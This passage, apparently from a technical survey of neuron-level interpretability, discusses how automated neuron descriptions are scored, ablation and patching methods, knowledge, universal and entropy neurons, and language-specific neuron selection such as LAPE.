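| all | hidden | 100% | 100% |
| top and random | output | 95% | 49% |
| top and random | hidden | 83% | 51% |

Adding false labels is like making a description too broad, and the restricted score detected this no better than chance. The correlation formula is therefore sound, but the choice of inputs makes the score unreliable. These results come from an image network, though the reasoning about rare cases applies equally to text.

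Having people check a description against more inputs is expensive. Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, used three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, at a cost of about $2.20 for each pair of neuron and description. The expected error in the estimated correlation was still about 20% to 25%, depending on the statistical method for combining the ratings.

### Every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

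In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2024) applied the explain-and-simulate method to all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This model's gated neurons can have positive or negative activations, so each neuron got one description for its strongest positive activations and another for its strongest negative ones. The two can be related. For example, one neuron was most negative on texts about places in the Pacific Northwest and most positive on texts with phrases such as "eastern Sierra" and "east coast".

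For each sign of a neuron's activation, an explainer wrote 25 candidate descriptions. A simulator scored them on 20 top-activating and five random texts that the explainer had not seen, and the program kept the best. In an example with five candidates, the scores ranged from 0.01 for "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" to 0.86 for a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Choi and colleagues trained small models to explain and simulate, which reduced the cost to 4.6 cents per neuron, or about $21,000 in total.

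They compared the results with descriptions that one of the authors wrote for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The machine's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human's 0.55. The human could use the simulator to test and revise descriptions, but made only about three attempts per neuron, while the machine made 25. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions. With a simulator that had no such training, the machine still scored higher, at 0.38 to the human's 0.34. The scores therefore depend heavily on the simulator and can't be compared directly with the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL.

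Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trained simulator may learn links between wording and activations that a human reader would not recognise, and so reward descriptions that are less useful to people. Their test texts were also mostly top-activating, so the score may have the weakness that Huang and colleagues had identified. Early users of the descriptions found a related problem when they came across "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible, and Choi and colleagues concluded that scores should put more weight on precision.

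### Descriptions that change with the texts

Even a description that fits every text in one collection may fail on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, and found that each collection suggested a clear but different concept. The top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and those from novels showed someone taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

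In this study, a neuron is one of the 768 axes of the layer's output for a whole sentence, not a hidden value of an MLP. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and 82% of those for randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

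Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together and each dataset in its own region. The sentences that lie furthest along any direction within one dataset are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common, even if the direction has no meaning. The results for random directions support this account. The illusion may be less severe for MLP neurons, whose axes form a privileged basis, but the experiment did not test them.

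Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along each axis. It did for about 23% to 30% of word-axis pairs in any single dataset, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four datasets, compared with almost none expected by chance.

Their advice was to test descriptions on several datasets. Choi and colleagues partly followed it by drawing half their texts from chatbot conversations and half from web pages, but they pooled the two instead of checking each description on both. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, used the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and found that the top texts for each neuron they studied came from at least two of these. They also studied only neurons that promote a particular next token,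 which they expected to behave more consistently. They concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single sentence about a polysemantic neuron will either omit some of its meanings or become too vague to predict much. Two recent methods produce several descriptions per neuron, but they divide the material at different stages.

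Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, group a neuron's texts by meaning before describing them. PRISM takes 1,000 texts spread over the top 1% of the neuron's activations, turns each into a vector that represents its meaning, and groups the vectors into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 most activating texts. PRISM measures polysemanticity by the average similarity between the five descriptions, and low similarity indicates many meanings. Seven people labelled and rated clusters for eight units, and their judgements broadly agreed with this measure.

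Kopf and colleagues scored descriptions by adapting the method of *CoSy*. A language model writes ten texts about the described concept. The score, called AUC, is the chance that one of these texts activates the neuron more than a random text does, so a useless description scores about 0.5. This method can detect the false alarms that top-and-random scoring misses, because its test texts come from the description rather than from the neuron's top activations.

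| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues' single description | 0.64 | not available |
| an "output-centric" description | not available | 0.55 |
| PRISM, average of the five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, best of the five | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last row, but taking the best of five scores gives PRISM an advantage over a method with a single attempt. If a neuron has five meanings, texts about any of them should activate it, so the average is the better guide. The average shows almost no gain on GPT-2 XL and is close to chance on Llama. PRISM usually finds one good description, but many of the others seem to describe what a cluster of texts has in common rather than what activates the neuron. The fixed number of clusters probably contributes, because PRISM writes five descriptions even for a neuron with one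 meaning. In a separate test, using more clusters improved the best description but made the average worse.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the descriptions instead. A language model first writes broad descriptions of the neuron's top texts, and a second step splits these into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in Python comments". The program then clusters similar conditions and keeps one from each cluster, so the number of meanings can vary between neurons. Finally, a model rewrites each description up to five times. Each time, it receives the earlier versions with their scores, proposes eight new ones, and keeps the best.

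Liu and colleagues tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models, scoring descriptions by the correlation between a simulator's predicted activations and the real ones. Rewriting the descriptions raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.489 to 0.589 in layer 5 of Qwen3-4B. The baseline was NeuronScope without the rewriting step, so the gains show that feedback helps, but not that several descriptions predict activations better than one. The paper also shows its descriptions beside those from Choi and colleagues' method, but without scores.

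NeuronScope found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in the other models. Some of these meanings overlap so much that counting descriptions is an unreliable way to count meanings. For one Llama neuron, Choi and colleagues' method gives a single description, the names of certain US university towns such as Corvallis and Rolla. NeuronScope gives three: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. The third includes the other two and may be too broad.

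### What activates a neuron and what it adds

All these descriptions cover the texts or images that activate a neuron, but not the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. In an example from OpenAI's summary, a neuron that activates on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be adding one to a count of sentences. The description "full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases.

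An output-side description covers what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The simplest way to get one is to multiply the neuron's output vector by the matrix that converts the stream into logits, which gives a number for each token in the vocabulary. The neuron directly promotes tokens with large positive numbers when its activation is positive and suppresses them when its activation is negative. This calculation leaves out the neuron's effects through later layers. A neuron's input-side and output-side descriptions need not match, as with the Llama neuron that promotes "John".

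Bills and colleagues did devise a score that involves the output. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions for the next token moved. As Atkinson and Feucht give it,

ablation score = 1 − (average shift with simulated activations) / (average shift with the neuron fixed at its mean)

The shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A score of 1 means the simulated activations work as well in the model as the real ones, and 0 means they work no better than a constant. The method takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute. Even a perfect ablation score would show only that the description "full stops" predicts the activations well enough to preserve the model's behaviour, not what the neuron contributes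 to that behaviour.

The "output-centric" descriptions in Kopf and colleagues' comparison come from a 2025 method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. They scored 0.55 on Llama neurons, slightly above PRISM's average, and 0.58 on sparse-autoencoder features in a Gemma model, above even PRISM's best description at 0.54. Information about a unit's outputs can therefore help predict which inputs activate it, at least for some units. But AUC measures only how well a description predicts activation, so a description that correctly stated a unit's effect could still get a low score. To test the stated effect, a researcher would have to change the unit's activation and check whether the tokens in the description became more or less likely.

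Huang and colleagues tested input-side descriptions this way. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They swapped values like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, on growing sets of neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions. These sets did about as well as random ones, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones were active on the concept did far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect, so the concept was partly concentrated in certain neurons, and choosing neurons by description had missed them. But that 20% was still hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron's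 value produced the expected change.

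## Testing what one neuron does by changing it

Researchers test what a neuron's activity does by overwriting it and measuring how the output changes. In the image networks below, a unit is usually a whole channel. In the language models, a neuron is a hidden value of an MLP block, except in two studies of ranking methods, where a neuron is an axis of a layer's output.

### Ways to overwrite an activation

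Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write mean ablation of a neuron in the last layer as

new residual stream = old residual stream + (*m* − *a*) × *w*

where *a* is the neuron's activation, *m* its average over many texts and *w* its output vector. If the activation is 3 and the average is 0.5, mean ablation adds −2.5*w* to the stream. Zero ablation puts 0 in place of *m* and adds −3*w*. In an earlier layer the immediate change is the same, but the later layers then react to it.

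Zero ablation removes everything the neuron adds, including any part that is the same for every input. Later layers may rely on that constant part, so damage from zeroing does not prove that the neuron carried information. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, but the mean can be a value the neuron never takes. Suppose a ReLU unit has an activation of 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 1, so mean ablation switches the unit on slightly for the 90% of images where it is normally off. This may be why Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting channels to their means did more damage than setting them to zero. Stolfo and colleagues sometimes use a milder version called clipping, which lowers an activation to its mean only where it exceeds the mean.

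Scaling multiplies the activation, for example by two, to test whether more activity produces more of the effect. It leaves an activation of zero unchanged, but a large factor pushes other activations beyond their normal range. Patching replaces the neuron's value with its value from another input, as in Huang and colleagues' test with years. That value is realistic, but the combination of values may not be, because one neuron has its value for the year 2000 while its neighbours still have theirs for 2023. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant of patching called causal tracing. The researcher adds noise to the key words of a prompt so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restores one internal state from the run without noise to see whether the right answer returns.

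All these changes act on a network that was trained with the neuron in place, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out. They cannot show whether a network could have learned the task without such a neuron.

### Do class-selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues asked whether the units that look most meaningful are also the most important. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

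selectivity = (*μ*ₘₐₓ − *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ) / (*μ*ₘₐₓ + *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ)

Here *μ*ₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 1 means that only one class activates the unit.

Morcos and colleagues then zeroed units one at a time and measured how much worse the network became. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity for classes had almost no relation to the damage (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, removing more selective units tended to do less damage (−0.428), mainly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others. They concluded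 that studying highly selective units may mislead researchers about how a network works, but added that units selective for features, such as fur or wheels, rather than classes might behave differently.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is too coarse a measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 equally common classes, so a fall of 23 points in one class lowers it by only 23/365 ≈ 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy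 on the waterfall class by 50 points.

When a unit is removed, the largest of the 365 changes in class accuracy will look big partly by chance, especially with 200 test images per class. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's representation at random, zeroed one axis of the rotated version and rotated it back. Removing these random directions lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing units did, so the units do specialise.

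The two papers agree about overall accuracy but differ on how well a unit's selectivity predicts its importance, and the evidence on that is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that the more selective a unit was, the more its removal hurt the worst-hit class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that this relation exists but is weak, with a correlation of magnitude about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant for every class.

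### Three voters and a null result

A selective unit can be unimportant because other units do the same job. Suppose three neurons each add 1 when a picture contains a dog, and the next layer detects a dog if the total is at least 2.

| Neurons left on | Total | Dog reported? |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 3 | yes |
| any two | 2 | yes |
| any one | 1 | no |
| none | 0 | no |

Suppose three neurons each add 1 to a total when a dog is present, and the network recognizes a dog when the total is at least 2. Zeroing any one neuron doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tests them separately might conclude that none of them helps recognize dogs. Yet zeroing any two stops the network from recognizing dogs. Gradients don't reveal the neurons' role either, because small changes to a total of 3 don't change the output. If one neuron is already off, zeroing either of the others stops recognition,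 so a neuron's measured effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

Real networks have such backups. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that its network withstood some damage because several units represented the same features. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that reliance on single-unit ablation could explain why studies of selectivity contradict each other. One way to avoid this problem is to encourage or penalise selectivity during training and compare the finished networks. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) summarises that work as finding that more selectivity made networks more robust to images altered to fool them, while less selectivity made them more robust to natural disturbances. So selective units are not simply harmful, although Morcos and colleagues had suspected they might be.

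Researchers can also remove several units at once. There are too many combinations to try them all, so they usually rank the units and remove them in order, starting with the highest-ranked.

### Removing and switching on labelled units

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) zeroed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier. They ranked the units by how much zeroing each one hurt the network's accuracy on a given class. For "ski resort", the four most important units were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. The network had to distinguish ski resorts from all other scenes, with chance at 50%.

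| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units are close to both necessary and sufficient for this class, and the same held on average across all 365 classes. The ranking came from training images and the accuracies from new ones, so the result is not explained by selecting units that fit chance patterns in the training images. However, the result concerns sets of units, not single ones. The units were also chosen without using their labels, and although it is encouraging that the labels suit a ski resort, that judgement was made afterwards.

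Experiments on image generators test the labels more directly. Bau and colleagues studied a generative adversarial network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures of churches. When they set the 20 units that best matched trees to zero, the area of trees in the pictures fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. The labelled units therefore help cause trees to appear, but other units produced the trees that remained.

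They also forced 20 door units to be active at chosen places. A door usually appeared when the place was on a wall, especially over a window, and its size and style fitted the building. Almost no doors appeared in the sky or on a tree. The effect of the intervention therefore depends on context, and testing it only in the sky would have shown almost no effect.

### Knowledge neurons

Language models can complete "The capital of Ireland is ___". Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons responsible in BERT. Let *P*(*v*) be the probability of the correct answer when one neuron's activation is set to *v*, and let *a* be its normal activation. The neuron's attribution score is

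score = *a* × ∫₀¹ *P*′(α*a*) dα

where *P*′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. This method, called integrated gradients, raises the activation from zero to its normal value and adds up the gradients along the way, in 20 steps. It is therefore less likely to mislead than a gradient taken at a single point.

Adding up a rate of change gives the total change, so the score as defined equals *P*(*a*) − *P*(0), the fall in probability that zero ablation would cause. If the probability is 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.15. In the example of the three voters, every score would be zero. BERT has 36,864 of these neurons, far too many to vary separately in the 13.3 seconds that Dai and colleagues report per fact, so the program presumably varies many together, which makes the equality approximate.

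The selection then has three steps:

1. Write several prompts that ask for the same fact in different words, about nine on average.
2. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
3. Keep the neurons that most of the prompts share. The required share starts at 70% and moves up or down until the average number of neurons is between two and five.

The third step is meant to discard neurons that respond to the wording. It also largely determines how many neurons the method returns, so the average of 4.13 per fact is weak evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

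Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered the probability by 1.47%. The larger fall was expected, because the score used to choose the knowledge neurons measures nearly the same thing. More independent evidence comes from sentences that Dai and colleagues collected from the web. The knowledge neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both halves of the fact, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first half. Dai and colleagues also edited the output vectors of about four neurons to replace one answer with another. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, and never did when they edited random neurons.

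Niu and colleagues ran the same search on grammar, looking for the neurons that make BERT choose "these" or "those" before a plural noun and "this" or "that" before a singular one. They found one neuron for the plural and another for the singular, in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts and about as sharply localised. Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons store patterns of words that occur together, which they do not count as knowledge of grammar or facts.

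They also object that the effects are too small. A 29% fall takes a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, so the same answer may still be the most likely. In the grammar tests, zeroing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices. An earlier evaluation they cite found that editing facts through knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

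Backups could explain the small effects, so the effects do not prove that the neurons have no part in recalling the fact. But if backups exist, the fact is not stored in those few neurons alone, and the strong form of the claim fails either way. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that a few neurons contribute measurably to an answer. Niu and colleagues also question whether a successful edit changes knowledge. They used a related method, which edits MLP weights, to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada. Given "Rome is the capital of", the edited model still continued with Italy.

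The scoring method is still in use after the dispute. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that learned features are better units of analysis than neurons, but it still locates knowledge neurons with a version of integrated gradients and a threshold.

### Neurons that recur across models

A search that begins with a fact can only find neurons for that fact. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) instead compared every neuron in one copy of GPT-2 with every neuron in four others over 100 million tokens. The five copies differed only in their random starting weights. A neuron's score is its correlation with its best match in each of the other copies, averaged over the four, minus the same average after a random rotation of the other copies' neurons. If the best matches average 0.8 and the rotated ones 0.2, the score is 0.6.

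With a cut-off of 0.5, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations. Many responded to one word, and others to a letter of the alphabet, the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical form or a topic. The remaining neurons may still be meaningful, because two copies could divide the same features among their neurons in different ways.

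Universality describes when neurons are active, so Gurnee and colleagues examined weights and ran interventions to find out what some of them do. In the later layers, many neurons promote a coherent set of tokens, such as years, while others suppress such a set. The suppressing neurons are most active when the next token does belong to the set, perhaps because they weaken a plausible but uncertain prediction. A concept label such as "years" would fit both kinds of neuron and hide their opposite effects.

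Another kind of neuron controls an attention head. Heads often put most of their attention on the first token of a text, which carries little information, and this effectively turns them off. Gurnee and colleagues deleted one such neuron's contribution to the input of a single head, leaving the rest of the model's computation up to that point unchanged. The head then attended less to the first token and produced a larger output. Restricting the ablation to one path shows which component the neuron affects as well as how large the effect is.

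They also found many groups of universal neurons that respond to nearly the same thing, which complicates ablation as the three voters do. Few of these neurons had identical weights, so those in the same group may respond differently to rarer inputs.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Gurnee and colleagues were puzzled by one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Its output vector was unusually long even though training penalises large weights, yet multiplying that vector by the matrix that produces the logits gave values close to zero. When they fixed the neuron's activation at a series of higher values, the model's ranking of the next tokens hardly changed, but its probabilities became more even.

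Layer normalisation explains this effect. It divides the residual stream by its own spread before the model computes the logits. A neuron that lengthens the stream in a direction that has no direct effect on the logits increases the divisor, which shrinks all the logits together. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the logits shrink to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the prediction is less certain. Entropy measures this uncertainty, so these neurons are called *entropy neurons*.

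Stolfo and colleagues tested the explanation by mean-ablating neurons in GPT-2 small twice, once normally and once with the divisor frozen at its original value. Freezing the divisor removed much of the ablation's effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

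Forcing an activation to a high value shows what a neuron can do, but Gurnee and colleagues caution that a model may not use it that way. Stolfo and colleagues therefore also looked at ordinary activity. They gave GPT-2 small the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row, which makes the second half easy to predict. One entropy neuron became more active in the second half, and clipping it to its average from the first half cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. On ordinary text, this neuron acts as a hedge by making correct predictions slightly worse but preventing large losses when the model is confident and wrong.

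Stolfo and colleagues also describe *token frequency neurons*, which shift the predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency in the training text. None of these neurons represents a topic or a word, so a search for concepts would miss what they do. An ablation that counted only changes in the top prediction would miss it too, much as overall accuracy did not show the bed unit's effect on bedrooms.

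### Information carried and information used

A probe can show that a neuron carries information about, say, grammatical gender, but the model may not use it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this distinction in a multilingual BERT, treating the 768 axes of a layer's output as neurons. They ranked the neurons in three ways: by their weights in a linear probe, by the accuracy of a probe that assumes Gaussian (bell-shaped) activations, and by the difference between each neuron's average activations for the two labels, a method called Probeless.

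The Gaussian probe generally predicted the labels best, partly by memorising words. To see which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked ones and counted how often the model then produced a different word. Zeroing was uninformative. In most cases they could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons without any effect on the output. They had more success with shifting each neuron from its average for one label towards its average for the other. For Spanish gender in layer 2, with the same 50 neurons from the Probeless ranking:

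| Change to the 50 neurons | Words changed | Words changed only in gender |
|---|---|---|
| set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| shifted towards the other gender | 49% | 37% |

The neurons appear irrelevant to the word's gender when they are zeroed, but appear to largely control it when their values are shifted. Perhaps zeroing leaves enough evidence for the original gender elsewhere, while shifting adds evidence for the other one. However, the shifts were up to eight times the normal gap between the averages, so they may have pushed the model into states that do not occur in normal use.

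Probeless usually did best in these interventions and the Gaussian ranking worst. Antverg and Belinkov infer that the neurons that carry information only partly overlap with those the model uses. The comparison between rankings is less secure, because Probeless picks the neurons with the largest gap between averages and the intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to that gap, so it also shifts Probeless's neurons the most.

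The choice of ranking method matters because different methods often pick different neurons. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six methods on parts of speech in BERT, again using the axes of a layer's output as neurons. For each method, they computed the average overlap (IoU) between its top neurons and those of the other five. This average ranged from 0.086 for the Gaussian method (about 8 shared neurons between two lists of 50) to 0.269 for Probeless (about 21), compared with 0.021 for random lists. Probeless shared up to 66% of its top neurons with a probe that combines the L1 and L2 penalties, while many other pairs shared 30% or less.

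Researchers usually judge a ranking of neurons by training a new classifier on its top neurons, but this barely separates good rankings from bad ones. In Fan and colleagues' test, a classifier trained on 100 neurons from the best ranking reached 98% accuracy, while one trained on 100 random neurons reached 92%. They propose agreement between ranking methods as a better standard, but concede that similar methods could agree with each other and score higher than a correct one. All six methods rank neurons by the information they carry, so even complete agreement wouldn't show whether the model uses that information.

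## Groups and subnetworks selected for a language, domain or task

Removing one neuron often changes little because other neurons have the same function. Many researchers therefore look for a *specialised group*, a set of neurons that together serve one language, subject or kind of task, and change the whole set at once. They usually compare two or more kinds of input and keep the neurons whose activity differs most between them. Finding candidates this way takes little computation, but the inputs usually differ in many ways, so the neurons may be responding to a difference the researcher did not intend to test.

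In this section, a neuron is a hidden value of an MLP block, except in the localiser studies, where a unit is an axis of a layer's output. In gated models, most studies of language neurons record only the gate value, SiLU(*g* · *x*), and ignore the up product that multiplies it.

### Language activation probability entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE) in *Language-Specific Neurons*. This selection rule is either adopted or disputed in most later work on language neurons.

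1. Run the model on Wikipedia text in each language, 100 million tokens per language, and record how often the neuron's gate value is above zero.
2. Divide each language's rate by the sum of the rates, so that the resulting shares *p*ₖ add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares, −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided that they are active often enough in at least one language.

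Suppose a neuron is active on 0.30 of the tokens in one language and 0.01 of the tokens in each of three others. The rates sum to 0.33, so the shares are 0.909 for the first language and 0.030 for each of the others. The entropy is 0.087 + 3 × 0.106, or about 0.40 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Four equal rates would give ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

Entropy depends only on the ratios between the rates, so a neuron with rates of 0.003, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0001 would also score 0.40, although it is almost never active. The last step removes such neurons with a cut-off at the 95th percentile of all the rates in the model. For LLaMA-2 70B the cut-off is 0.515, so this step would also remove the neuron with a top rate of 0.30.

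The score also depends on which languages the researcher includes. A neuron with a rate of 0.60 for Spanish and 0.01 for each of three unrelated languages scores 0.24. If the researcher adds Portuguese, and the neuron's rate for it is 0.55, the score rises to 0.82 and the neuron no longer looks specific to Spanish.

Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language neurons among the 2.29 million neurons in LLaMA-2 70B. Only 836 were for English, compared with about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the six other languages. The second layer had about 7,000 and the last four layers had more than 1,000 each, but layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each. Translations of the same sentence had the most similar representations in the middle of the network. Tang and colleagues infer that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the last layers convert it back into words.

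They then set each language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Some of the results:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
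| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Each language's score falls most when its own neurons are zeroed, but this can also lower the scores of other languages. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowers the French score by 1.62 points and the Spanish score by 1.50, so it would be misleading to call them Spanish-only.

### Neurons that signal by negative values

LAPE counts a neuron as on when its gate value is above zero and off otherwise, which hides some differences between languages. Suppose a neuron's gate value is around 2.0 on Japanese text and around 0.5 on text in six other languages. It is always on, so all seven activation rates are 1 and the entropy is at its maximum. Another neuron might have a gate value of about −0.05 on English and −0.25 on everything else. It is never on, so it fails the cut-off. A program could still use the first neuron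 to identify Japanese text and the second to identify English.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares whole distributions of gate values instead. If *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are a neuron's distributions for two languages, their overlap is

overlap = ∫ min(*p*(*v*), *q*(*v*)) d*v*

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common. The program divides the languages into two clusters so that the largest overlap between a language in one and a language in the other is as small as possible. It keeps the neurons for which this overlap is lowest and assigns each to the languages in its smaller cluster.

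Between 63% and 72% of the neurons that this method assigned to English alone had a negative average gate value on English text. The researchers tested the neurons by replacing their values with the averages for other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the values of LAPE's English neurons caused no measurable damage, while doing the same to the new method's English neurons raised the model's loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47 nats. That increase multiplies the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by more than four.

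Neurons with negative averages also differ in function from those with positive averages. When the researchers tried to switch the model from English to another language, changing the negative English neurons worked 75% of the time on average, compared with 15% for the positive ones and 1% for the neurons LAPE selected. When they tried to switch it from another language to English, the success rate was about 96% for both the positive neurons and LAPE's, and 71% for the negative ones.

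Unlike the gate value, a neuron's full activation, which includes the up product, is positive about half the time in every language, so counting positive values does little to distinguish languages. In the two models tested, selecting neurons by full activation instead of gate value reduced LAPE's selectivity (the damage to the target language divided by the damage to others) by 74% to 80%, and the distribution method's by 29% to 37%.

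### Visual domains, modalities and cultures

The same method works for any inputs that a researcher can sort into categories. MMNeuron, a 2024 study of models that take images as well as text, replaces the languages with visual domains. According to Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, manipulating the neurons it selected improved accuracy on domain-specific tasks by 10%. MINER looks for neurons specific to a modality, such as text or images. Because one input can contain several modalities, it has to compare tokens rather than whole inputs. In both cases the categories also differ in other ways, so a neuron that is active mainly for medical scans, for example, might respond to grey images in general.

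Culture is harder to isolate because text about a culture is always written in some language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, assembled texts about six cultures, including proverbs, survey answers on values, and literature, and computed the entropy over cultures instead of languages. They then removed every neuron that LAPE had already assigned to the matching language. On average over four models, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, which they call "pure" culture neurons. They report that they could change culture neurons independently of language neurons.

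The 56.7% figure depends on LAPE's cutoff. A neuron just outside the 1% most language-specific neurons counts as unrelated to language, even if it is nearly as specific as one just inside. The language neurons were also identified using Wikipedia text and the culture neurons using a mixture of 69 datasets, so some "pure" culture neurons may respond to a style of writing that Wikipedia lacks, such as survey statements. Comparing matched texts about different cultures in the same language would be a better test.

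### Localisers borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by scanning people while they read sentences and lists of made-up words, then keeping the areas that respond more to sentences. This method is called a *functional localiser*. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models by selecting the units that best distinguished sentences from lists of made-up words. They found that ablating these units impaired language performance more than ablating the same number of other units.

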